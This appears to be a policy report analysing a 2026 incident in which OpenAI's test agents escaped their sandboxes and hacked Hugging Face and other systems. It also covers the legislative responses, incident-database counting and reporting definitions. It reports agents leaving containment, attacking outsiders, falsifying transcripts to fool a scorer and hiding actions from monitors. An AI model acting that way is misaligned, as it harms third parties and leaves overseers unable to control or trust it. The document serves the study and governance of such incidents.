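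Anthropic did not sign Nvidia's letter. Amodei wrote in a statement on July 27 that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He called instead for keeping advanced chips out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also disputed the signatories' claim about security, arguing that broad access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers, since a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defense would take years.

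David Sacks, the investor and Trump adviser, had already said that the leading closed companies wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Still dissatisfied, he now accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for training on the world's writing without permission while calling it theft when a competitor trained on Claude's output. This accusation raises a fair question about intellectual property but has no bearing on whether open models are dangerous. Sacks's charge of self-interest is also weaker against the testing proposal than against a ban, since Amodei wanted the same tests for Anthropic's own models, though a large company could still bear a fixed cost of testing more easily than a small one.

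Restrictions on open weights would not have prevented the breach, because the attackers were closed models, and most of them ran on a prototype that nobody outside OpenAI could use. Representative Ted Lieu made this point in an August interview, saying that "advanced closed-weight models" were hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

The breach does support part of the warning about open weights, though. It showed what current models can do without their filters, and anyone who downloads an equally capable open model may be able to remove its filters. Platformer pointed out that a company can suspend the account of someone who misuses a closed model, but the developer of an open model cannot. That advantage did little good in July. OpenAI had complete control over its agents but did not connect them with the attack until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

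Nvidia's letter had said that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and the breach partly supports this. No outsider could have seen the agents' activity inside OpenAI in May and June, but Hugging Face detected the attack on itself before OpenAI did. An attack on computers cannot settle whether Amodei's argument about viruses is right.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu's office wrote in the press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone "rogue" and that the bill addressed the problems behind the breach.

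However, the posted draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) drew attention to the date, although its headline is wrong about when the sponsors introduced the bill. The bill clearly fits what Kingdon described, since the sponsors had finished a draft before they could have known about the breach they cited to support it.

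The act would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to remain able to stop the system, cut off users and shut the system down. It would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, and fine the company as much as $20 million a day for defying the order.

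Covered incidents include interfering with a shutdown, hiding actions from a monitoring system, and pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. The agents' falsified transcripts might well have counted as hiding their actions, but a covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would apparently not trigger the emergency power.

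A lawyer could argue that this was not red-teaming, because the act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had reached the open internet. But the act does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a good defense. It is also unclear whether OpenAI met the revenue condition. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 and never released the prototype, so neither model had earned anything the year before. If "such technology" means a company's AI products as a whole, OpenAI would easily qualify. If it means a particular model, the act would not cover any company's newest model unless the department used its power to adjust the definitions.

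A sensible reason to exempt tests is that companies might run fewer of them if they had to report every time researchers deliberately provoked a model into resisting shutdown. An exemption that ended once a model affected someone else's systems would keep that benefit, and the breach would still have to be reported.

Even without the exemption, a shutdown requirement would probably have changed little. OpenAI could have stopped its test when the alert came on June 27, but its on-call staff let it continue. During the attack, nobody at the company knew there was anything to stop. Semafor raised a different objection, that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch. That may matter in future cases, but in this one the people in charge did not try to use the controls they had.

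The reporting duty received much less attention but might have done more. An OpenAI team noticed an agent's forbidden internet access in late May. If tests had not been exempt and the company had recognized this as a covered incident, a report would have been due around June 10, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A report on the June 27 alert would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack. The department would still have needed to understand the report and act on it. Hugging Face could not have obtained a copy through a freedom of information request, because the act exempts these reports from freedom of information laws.

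Critics on the right objected to the power itself. Charles (2026) warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". This is exaggerated, because the department would first have to determine that an incident had occurred, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. But someone who distrusts the department has some reason to worry, because the company would have to obey in the meantime, and its petition would fail automatically if the department ignored it for five days.

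### Other remedies that people attached to the breach

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill on July 21, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, so he too had presumably drafted it earlier. It would create a framework for testing advanced models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The breach happened during a test of an unreleased model. Testing before release is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but a law that required more tests of hacking ability could lead to more such accidents unless it also governed how companies run the tests. The facts better support the conclusion of Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, quoted by Common Dreams, that the government needs to see what companies are building and what their AIs are doing, and cannot rely only on tests just before release.

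Kate Klonick's call for independent audits of testing practices addressed the breach more directly than any of the bills did. Auditors would probably not have found the unknown software flaws that the agents used, but with enough access they could have noticed that thousands of sandboxes shared one service that did not keep its users apart. They could also have asked who had the authority to stop a test. Klonick also wanted liability to third parties, which would work less directly, by giving OpenAI a financial reason to look for these problems itself.

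On July 31, the consumer group Public Citizen organized a letter to Congress signed by more than 40 organizations and several academics. In *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, they asked for a congressional investigation and binding standards on safety, containment and independent oversight. Some of the organizations work on AI safety, but many work on climate, voting rights and cryptocurrency mining. In a separate statement, *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, Public Citizen's policy director J.B. Branch answered the Nvidia alliance by calling for mandatory testing, audits, incident reporting and regulators who could remove dangerous systems.

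The breach is good evidence for Public Citizen's claim that voluntary commitments were not enough at OpenAI. No law required the company to secure its tests to any particular standard, and it did not secure them well. A containment standard or an audit might have helped. A power to remove systems from the market would not have affected the prototype, which was never on it. The signatories also asked Congress to preserve the states' authority over AI. They may be right, but the breach does not show whether state or federal officials would have supervised OpenAI better.

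ControlAI used the breach to renew its call for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A ban strict enough to cover OpenAI's prototype would have prevented the breach, but a ban on only clearly superhuman systems would not, because the prototype was about the size of a model that OpenAI already sold. The agents' behavior supports ControlAI's view that developers cannot yet control what they build, but other evidence is needed to show that this could lead to extinction. ControlAI was also willing to accept much less than a ban. Its US executive director, Connor Leahy, endorsed the Kill Switch Act as "a great step in the right direction".

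Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's business school, thought policy should above all encourage companies to disclose problems quickly and fix them together, Buie-Moltz reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. He argued that companies might hide what they found if a report automatically led to punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compared AI incidents to product recalls, in which companies often discover defects that nobody else can see. Parker thought companies needed both incentives to come forward and credible consequences if they did not.

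OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 is weak support for Laseter. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and found the address of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. The earlier warnings are a better test, and they are evidence against relying on goodwill. No reporting rule threatened OpenAI with an automatic shutdown in May or June, yet it told the public nothing about the agents' activity until August. It did report a software flaw to the maker on July 6, which is the kind of cooperation Laseter wants to protect. Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 that its models had hacked three companies during tests may also support him better than OpenAI's disclosure does. Parker's combination of incentives and penalties fits this record better than protection alone.

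### Who changed position

The table compares the main organizations and politicians.

| Party | Before the breach | Reading of the breach | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | AI safety requires openness | Defenders need broad access to AI | Same |
| Nvidia | Supported open models | Open models are defensive tools | Same, with a new alliance |
| OpenAI | Reportedly lobbied for limits on Chinese open models | A problem for the whole industry | Signed the letter for open models; paused some training in September |
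| Anthropic | Warned about open weights; supported testing | Not central to Amodei's reported case on open weights | Same on open weights; called for a slowdown in September |
| David Sacks | Accused closed companies of seeking protection from competitors | Argued mainly about distillation | Same |
| Lieu and Moran | Had drafted a shutdown bill | Proof that a shutdown power is urgent | Same bill |
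| Public Citizen | Wanted binding rules | Voluntary commitments have failed | Same, plus an investigation |
| ControlAI | Wanted a ban on superintelligence | A warning of worse to come | Same, while backing the shutdown bill |

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, is the clearest case of someone who tried to change a bill because of the breach. He cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill grew out of an early June draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would require audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In August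 Subramanyam asked for new language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*), which would at least address what went wrong in the breach.

OpenAI may not have changed its mind when it signed the letter for open models, though it appears to have. The letter dealt mainly with restrictions on open models, and a company can support openness in general while still wanting limits on Chinese competitors. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that it favored openness within a "national framework" but did not explain how that would work.

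OpenAI and Anthropic went further in September. The *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amodei called on the industry to slow its development of more capable models and promised outside evaluators access inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and said he would match the commitment. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models on September 25. By then, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about extinction, and several companies had disclosed more intrusions, including some by OpenAI's agents into government websites. The July breach probably contributed, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the later events.

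### What became of the bills

In Kingdon's terms, Washington had a problem and several proposals but lacked the political conditions to pass one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on September 15 that there was no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. The next day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged the window for action before the November elections "essentially shut". House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

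On September 29 Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier in the month, signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The companies committed to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. If the auditors examine how companies run their tests, the accord could cover some of what Klonick wanted, but it lacks the force of law that Public Citizen considered essential.

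At the end of November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its prospects had improved somewhat because House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, had elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He wanted Congress to pass the bill before January.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding new duties for AI developers on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lieu would reject a bill that prevented states from requiring more than federal rules do. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would leave stronger state laws in place, but no revised bill text had appeared by the end of the month. Lieu was also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which are more closely related to the failures at OpenAI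 than the power to shut a system down is.

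## What gets counted: incident databases and reporting laws

Several of the bills that followed the Hugging Face breach would make companies report AI incidents. Journalists cite the growing number of entries in public incident databases as a sign that AI is doing more harm. In both cases, someone has to decide what counts as an incident, and where one incident ends and the next begins.

### How a press report becomes a record

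The AI Incident Database, started by the researcher Sean McGregor, is a public archive of reports about harm involving AI. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), aviation inspired the database's goal of making AI much safer through incident reporting.

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or company statement. The AI Incident Database asks people to submit an event even when they doubt that it qualifies. An editor then follows the procedure that Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. The editor saves the document as a report, without changing its wording, and asks five questions:

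- Did a specific event take place?
- Did it involve an identifiable AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
- Would the harm probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI?
- Did the event harm someone or something, or nearly do so?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

These questions exclude some well-known stories. Colonel Hamilton's drone was a thought experiment and Claude's blackmail threats happened in a test, so neither would normally count as an incident. The database has a separate category, "issues", for dangers that have not yet produced an event.

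The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD counts them as hazards. For a near miss to qualify, the database's editors look for evidence that something outside the system prevented the harm. An event in which a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one in which the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't.

The editor then checks whether the database already covers the event. Later articles, lawsuits and regulators' notices about the same event go into the existing record. A separate event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm is called a "variant". A long campaign can have one record for the whole campaign and separate records for its best-documented parts.

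Next, the editor names the parties. The developer is whoever built or trained the system, and the deployer is whoever chose to use or operate it. Two more fields list the harmed or nearly harmed parties and the systems involved. Atherton and McGregor warn that naming a system does not mean it was solely responsible or that its developer broke the law. The public page marks these roles as "alleged".

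The editor also writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, adding words like "reportedly" where the facts are disputed. The database originally had no titles. McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explained that descriptions change as people learn more, and that the participating companies and nonprofits would struggle to agree on titles. Because a title frames an incident in very few words, omitting titles kept the database out of some disputes over framing. Editors must now write titles and are told to avoid rhetoric and conclusions that go beyond the sources.

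Classification is the last step, and many records in the AI Incident Database never reach it. Two research teams have supplied taxonomies, one for kinds of harm and one for technical causes. When Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed the database in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), it had more than 750 incidents. Only 214 had been classified by harm and 188 by cause.

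### Other collections

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also takes public submissions, which editors review. It covers controversies as well as incidents.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the method the OECD introduced in November 2024. A news service processed more than 150,000 articles a day and grouped those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concerned AI. One language model discarded the events that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one labeled the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then labeled each article separately, and the event took the most common label. Another model used three articles from prominent outlets to write a title and summary and assign a harm type. A model then compared the summary with the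 ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decided whether any described the same event.

OpenAI made all of these models. If the OECD was still using them in July 2026, it classified OpenAI's own breach with their help. Nothing suggests that this biased the result in OpenAI's favor, but it is awkward to use a developer's models to classify that developer's incidents.

According to *How is AI harming us?*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tracker applies language models to the AI Incident Database's records. Its total is therefore not an independent count and cannot confirm the database's total. The OECD figure below comes from a page whose newest entry was dated December 5, 2026.

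| Collection | Who decides what goes in | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors | About 1,600 incidents |
| AIAAIC | Editors | Hundreds of entries, as of 2025 |
| OECD monitor | Language models | About 19,660 incidents and hazards |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's editors | The same 1,600 incidents |

The OECD monitor is also growing much faster. It had about 18,935 entries when its newest was dated November 10, and it gained roughly 29 a day over the next 25 days. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, or fewer than two a day. Both collections draw heavily on the press, so most of this gap comes from their rules and from the time human editors need.

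### Events that are hard to count

Paeth and colleagues, who had edited or worked with the AI Incident Database for years, described four recurring problems, including how to decide when an incident starts and ends. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped the authorities wrongly accuse families of fraud. Nobody knows exactly when its faulty parts came into use, and the harm continued long afterward because some children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as thousands, one for each family.

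Repeated incidents are also hard to count. A popular chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of people, and an investigation into a car's software may group many crashes without enough detail to tell them apart. The category of variants was meant to help with this, but someone still has to notice and describe each event.

Some harms affect society without a clear individual victim. One record concerns YouTube's algorithm, which reportedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result, though it is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed. The editors include such cases but find them the hardest to compare with others.

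The last problem is missing information. Companies may withhold some facts, and others may be lost, for example if someone destroys the logs. Even complete logs record only what happened, so an editor must still judge whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues concluded that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. They recommended marking which facts are known and which are only likely, as the taxonomy of technical causes already does.

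The Hugging Face breach raises most of these problems. It began in May, on July 9 or on July 11, depending on which events count. The AI Incident Database uses July 11, a date its editor inferred from Hugging Face's account.

### How far classifiers agree

People often classify an incident differently even when they read the same reports. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. They used only the attached reports and followed the same instructions as the tracker's language models.

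For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with each disagreement weighted by the square of the distance between the two ratings. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' agreement was 0.31 on severity of harm ("fair" on the usual scale) and 0.56 on the incident's risk level under the EU AI Act ("moderate").

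The reviewers then resolved their disagreements, and the team compared eight language models with the agreed answers. Several models matched or exceeded the human score on severity, but that score was low. Four of the eight scored below zero on the EU risk level, which is worse than chance. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose clearer instructions. With those instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human scores on all five classifications.

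The team wrote the instructions after seeing mistakes on these ten incidents, so that result needs a test on new incidents, which the team plans to run. The sample is also so small that changing one incident moves some scores by ten percentage points.

The percentages published by MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* should carry wide margins of error. An older version put 3 percent of incidents in the EU's "unacceptable" risk category and 35 percent in "high risk". A later MIT page gives 5 and 26 percent. The incidents may have changed, but classifying them with a new model or new instructions could also shift the percentages.

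### Why entries can rise without more harm

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AI's potential for harm had become clearer, citing the AI Incident Database. Reported incidents had risen 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and those from the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024.

The number of entries in an incident database depends on how many harmful events occur, what share of them become public, what share of those an editor or a program records, and how many records each event receives. The last three can change the count even when the number of harmful events doesn't. For example, if the share of events that became public rose from 2 percent to 3 percent and nothing else changed, the count would rise by half.

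An editor's interests can greatly affect which incidents a database includes. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database's editor describes how reports of faked election videos led him to search Kosovo's local press and work backward. About 15 of the 148 incidents added from May through July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search also preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, so it probably made the database less biased even though it distorted the trend.

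The same batch includes events from 2020, 2021 and 2023. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that totals for past years keep changing as older events are added. The count for a recent year is also likely to be incomplete at first, which can hide a rise, although other effects can make one appear where there is none.

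Atherton and McGregor expect the database to contain too many cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and the English-language press, and too few from inside private organizations. McGregor had already observed in a 2020 paper that heavily reported incidents tend to be more damaging or sensational. The MIT figures fit this expectation. About half of the incidents were intentional, the most common type of system made deepfake videos, and only 2 percent happened before a system's release. A deepfake has to circulate to have its intended effect, but a company can keep a failed test private for months, as OpenAI did.

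The OECD adjusts for growing press interest by dividing its count of incidents by the volume of all AI news, and by that measure incidents have declined. This shows that news about AI has grown faster than news about AI incidents. The measure is a poor guide to safety because the denominator also includes news about product launches and share prices. Calculating a true rate would require the number of uses, miles driven or agent runs, which companies mostly don't publish. The counts are still useful as a minimum, since each well-documented record describes something people can learn from.

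### The breach in two databases

The AI Incident Database has one record of the breach, *Incident 1604*, titled "OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation". The record lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer, and OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties. It gives no category of harm.

This title is more cautious than the database's guide requires. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to state an event directly once a company has admitted it, and OpenAI admitted this one on July 21. The list of harmed parties also leaves out the Modal customer and the owners of the four accounts on other services.

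The record had 12 attached reports, three of them statements by OpenAI or Hugging Face. They included neither OpenAI's technical report of August 26 nor the account by Wijk and colleagues. The description still says that the models accessed test solutions and omits their interest in the scorer, but an editor's note covers some later findings, including a reconstruction that outside researchers published in September.

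The OECD monitor had at least 11 records of the breach, dated from July 20 to August 27. The earliest, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), appeared before OpenAI came forward. A day later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classified the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dated the hack to July 22, the day after OpenAI's announcement.

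Two records classified the breach as a hazard. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) reported breaches at several companies in its summary, then explained the hazard label by stating that "no direct harm has occurred yet". OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the breach to an experimental mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software probably confused an article about that feature with the highly persistent prototype that carried out most of the attack. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combined cases from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in wording that could suggest all three companies' models had attacked Hugging Face.

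| Record | Presented as responsible | Type | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | OpenAI, as developer and deployer | Incident | No category |
| OECD, July 20 | An autonomous agent | Incident | Property, reputation |
| OECD, July 21 | OpenAI's models | Incident | Critical infrastructure in the explanation; property and reputation in the tags |
| OECD, July 31 | OpenAI's agents | Hazard | None in the explanation; property and reputation in the tags |
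| OECD, August 23 | Models from three companies | Incident | Human rights, property, reputation |
| OECD, August 27 | A mode of Codex | Hazard | None in the explanation; property in the tags |

The OECD's method accounts for most of the duplicates. Its software added articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warned that the software would probably record later articles as a separate event. Stories about the breach kept appearing for months. An incident therefore tends to gain records when its details come out slowly, so a company that disclosed everything on the first day could have fewer records than one that released details gradually.

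The two databases also record responsibility differently. The AI Incident Database has fields for who built and who operated a system, so a reader can see that OpenAI did both. The OECD's public record pages have no such fields, and their titles usually make the AI the subject of the sentence. The OECD monitor takes this wording from the press, which had taken much of it from OpenAI.

### One event, many units

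Counts from inside AI companies are even harder to compare with public ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) contains 44 incidents, and Axios reported in September 2026 that tens of thousands were under review. The AI Incident Database had about 1,600 worldwide, across every kind of AI. These numbers are compatible because they use different units, as the breach shows.

| Unit | Number in the breach |
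|---|---|
| AI Incident Database records | 1 |
| OECD records | At least 11 |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Attacker actions that Hugging Face recovered | About 17,600 |
| Messages and files on the agents' board | More than 70,000 |
| Shortened web links that the agents created | Nearly 1 million |

A company that searches its logs will usually count runs, transcripts or alerts. If it gives the same flawed task to 5,000 agents and a fifth of them break a rule, it has 1,000 cases with a single cause. The AI Incident Database would record these cases as one incident at most, and only if they caused or nearly caused harm outside the test and someone made them public. One of its records from September covers 53 instances in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted users' images on outside websites. Another covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly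 banned by mistake.

Editors can also divide similar events into records differently. The AI Incident Database has one record for an Anthropic model that scanned about 9,000 internet targets during a test and compromised a real company's application. It has another for a software package that ran on 15 real systems and gave Claude credentials for a security company's infrastructure. It has only one record for OpenAI's agents entering Hugging Face, a Modal customer's application and four other accounts. Ranking Anthropic and OpenAI by number of records would therefore reflect the editors' decisions more than the companies' safety.

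Which of these units is best depends on the purpose. A count of agents shows how common a behavior is, if the company also discloses how many agents it ran. A count of causes shows how many problems need fixing, and a count of affected outsiders comes closest to measuring harm. An internal figure reported without its unit can alarm or reassure people for no good reason. A company that looks harder will find more, so a large number may partly reflect good monitoring.

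### "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act

Legal definitions matter more than database rules because they can force a company to disclose what it would rather keep private. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law and AI, explains why the breach fits the definition poorly.

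| Kind of serious incident | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| A death or serious harm to someone's health | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No, since Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law |
| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Nothing public suggests it |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful, since "property" here seems to mean physical objects |

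The OECD's monitor, by contrast, tagged the breach as "Economic/Property" harm, even though it caused no physical damage. The breach can therefore count as property damage in the OECD's database but not under the EU's law, although both definitions use the word "property".

The act's definition of a serious incident fits general-purpose models poorly because legislators first wrote the act for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as screening job applicants. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared but kept the old definition.

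The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, contains similar wording. LawAI argues that this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, such as the theft of its weights, because the guidelines also mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself to an outside system. That reading is sensible, since the reporting duty exists to warn regulators about dangerous models, but the wording could also refer only to attacks on a model. Neither document binds a court, and a company could reasonably reply that the Commission cannot rewrite a definition through guidelines.

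Another difficulty is that the act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the attacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, went on sale on July 9, when the agents were already at work. LawAI considers Sol the more natural trigger for a report. The definition covers incidents that a model "directly or indirectly" leads to, and a useful report about Sol's part would have to describe the prototype too.

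OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry for software written in Ruby, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported its agents' breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI, which favors broader reporting duties, suspects that the unclear definition is partly responsible. That is plausible, though OpenAI may have reported the Hugging Face breach mainly because it was already widely known.

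LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that attacks by a model count and to say whether near misses do. It also suggests rewarding companies that report, possibly with aviation-style protection from penalties. The code of practice already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### American definitions

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has four categories of "critical safety incident". Three of them require serious harm to have happened already:

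- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft, that causes death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage

The breach fits none of these. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents' falsified transcripts might qualify, though OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which has little to do with mass casualties. LawAI objects that no developer can judge such a condition with confidence, and a developer that is unsure has an obvious reason not to report.

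SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and public information does not show whether the prototype passed that threshold. Even when an incident qualifies, the company must tell the state only the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The public receives an annual summary. An executive order has since directed state officials to recommend a definition that would cover events like the breach. LawAI proposes categories that an observer can check, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm follows.

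New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident but takes effect only in January 2027, so it imposed no duty in July. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have fit the breach better than California's law, SB 53. Its possible incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, but either counted only if it provided evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to SB 53, and it took on much of that law's difficulty in covering the breach.

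The FRONTIER Act, still a bill in Congress, would go further because three of its four reporting triggers require no harm: unauthorized access to model weights, deception that subverts the developer's controls, and loss of control of a model. The deception trigger excludes tests designed to provoke deception. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so the falsified transcripts would probably meet this trigger. An agent that leaves its sandbox and attacks another company also seems a clear case of lost control, though the bill would be stronger if it explicitly included such cases.

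Companies would have 72 hours to report. If OpenAI had recognized the activity behind the June 27 alert as a loss of control, its report would have been due on June 30, nine days before the attack began. The Kill Switch Act, even without its exemption for tests, would have let the company wait until July 12.

Requiring reports even when no harm has occurred could produce more of them than officials can handle. If companies had to file a federal report for every agent that breaks out of its sandbox, the tens of thousands of cases in their internal reviews could reach an office that has no means of sorting them. Companies might also look less carefully for incidents if they had a legal duty to report each one they found. LawAI's proposal for California partly addresses this by requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Officials could reduce the volume by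 asking for one report per cause, with the number of agents and outside parties involved, much as the AI Incident Database groups its reports.

### The Commission's inquiry

The EU may be the first to test its definition. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report relayed by The Next Web. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

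Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption puts these tests outside the Commission's authority. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Although the agents acted on real companies, the act uses that phrase for trials that a provider deliberately sets up outside the laboratory, so it fits an accident poorly.

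The exemption seems strongest for OpenAI's prototype and weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol. LawAI points out that the act requires providers to test their models against attacks and misuse, so testing a model with reduced safeguards does not take it outside the law. Some legal scholars also hold that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although regulators cannot enforce the rules until its release. That argument would cover Sol even before July 9, but not a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell.

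Anthropic may have a better claim to the exemption in at least one of its cases. The AI Incident Database describes the model that scanned 9,000 targets as an internal research model. If no released model took part, the Commission could not use LawAI's argument about Sol and would have to show that the act covers internal models on their own. Both companies gain from a broad exemption, and the Commission has a reason to show that its new powers work. The act's text allows either reading, so a court may have to decide.

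## What outside investigators were allowed to see at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt studied the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, supplied the records, and could remove non-public information from their report. Unlike the European Commission, which can evaluate a company's models without its consent, they depended on OpenAI's cooperation. They still learned things that OpenAI had missed or played down, such as how strongly the agents were inclined to fool the scorer.

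Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research and joined the inquiry as a METR contractor. OpenAI let him in although he had publicly pressed the company for answers in July.

### Seven questions

On July 28, METR published a post about how outsiders could investigate a model's behavior after an incident. The next day it agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which Wijk and colleagues list in their report:

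1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for tests?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their key actions, in order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym, the hacking test, contribute to the misaligned behavior?

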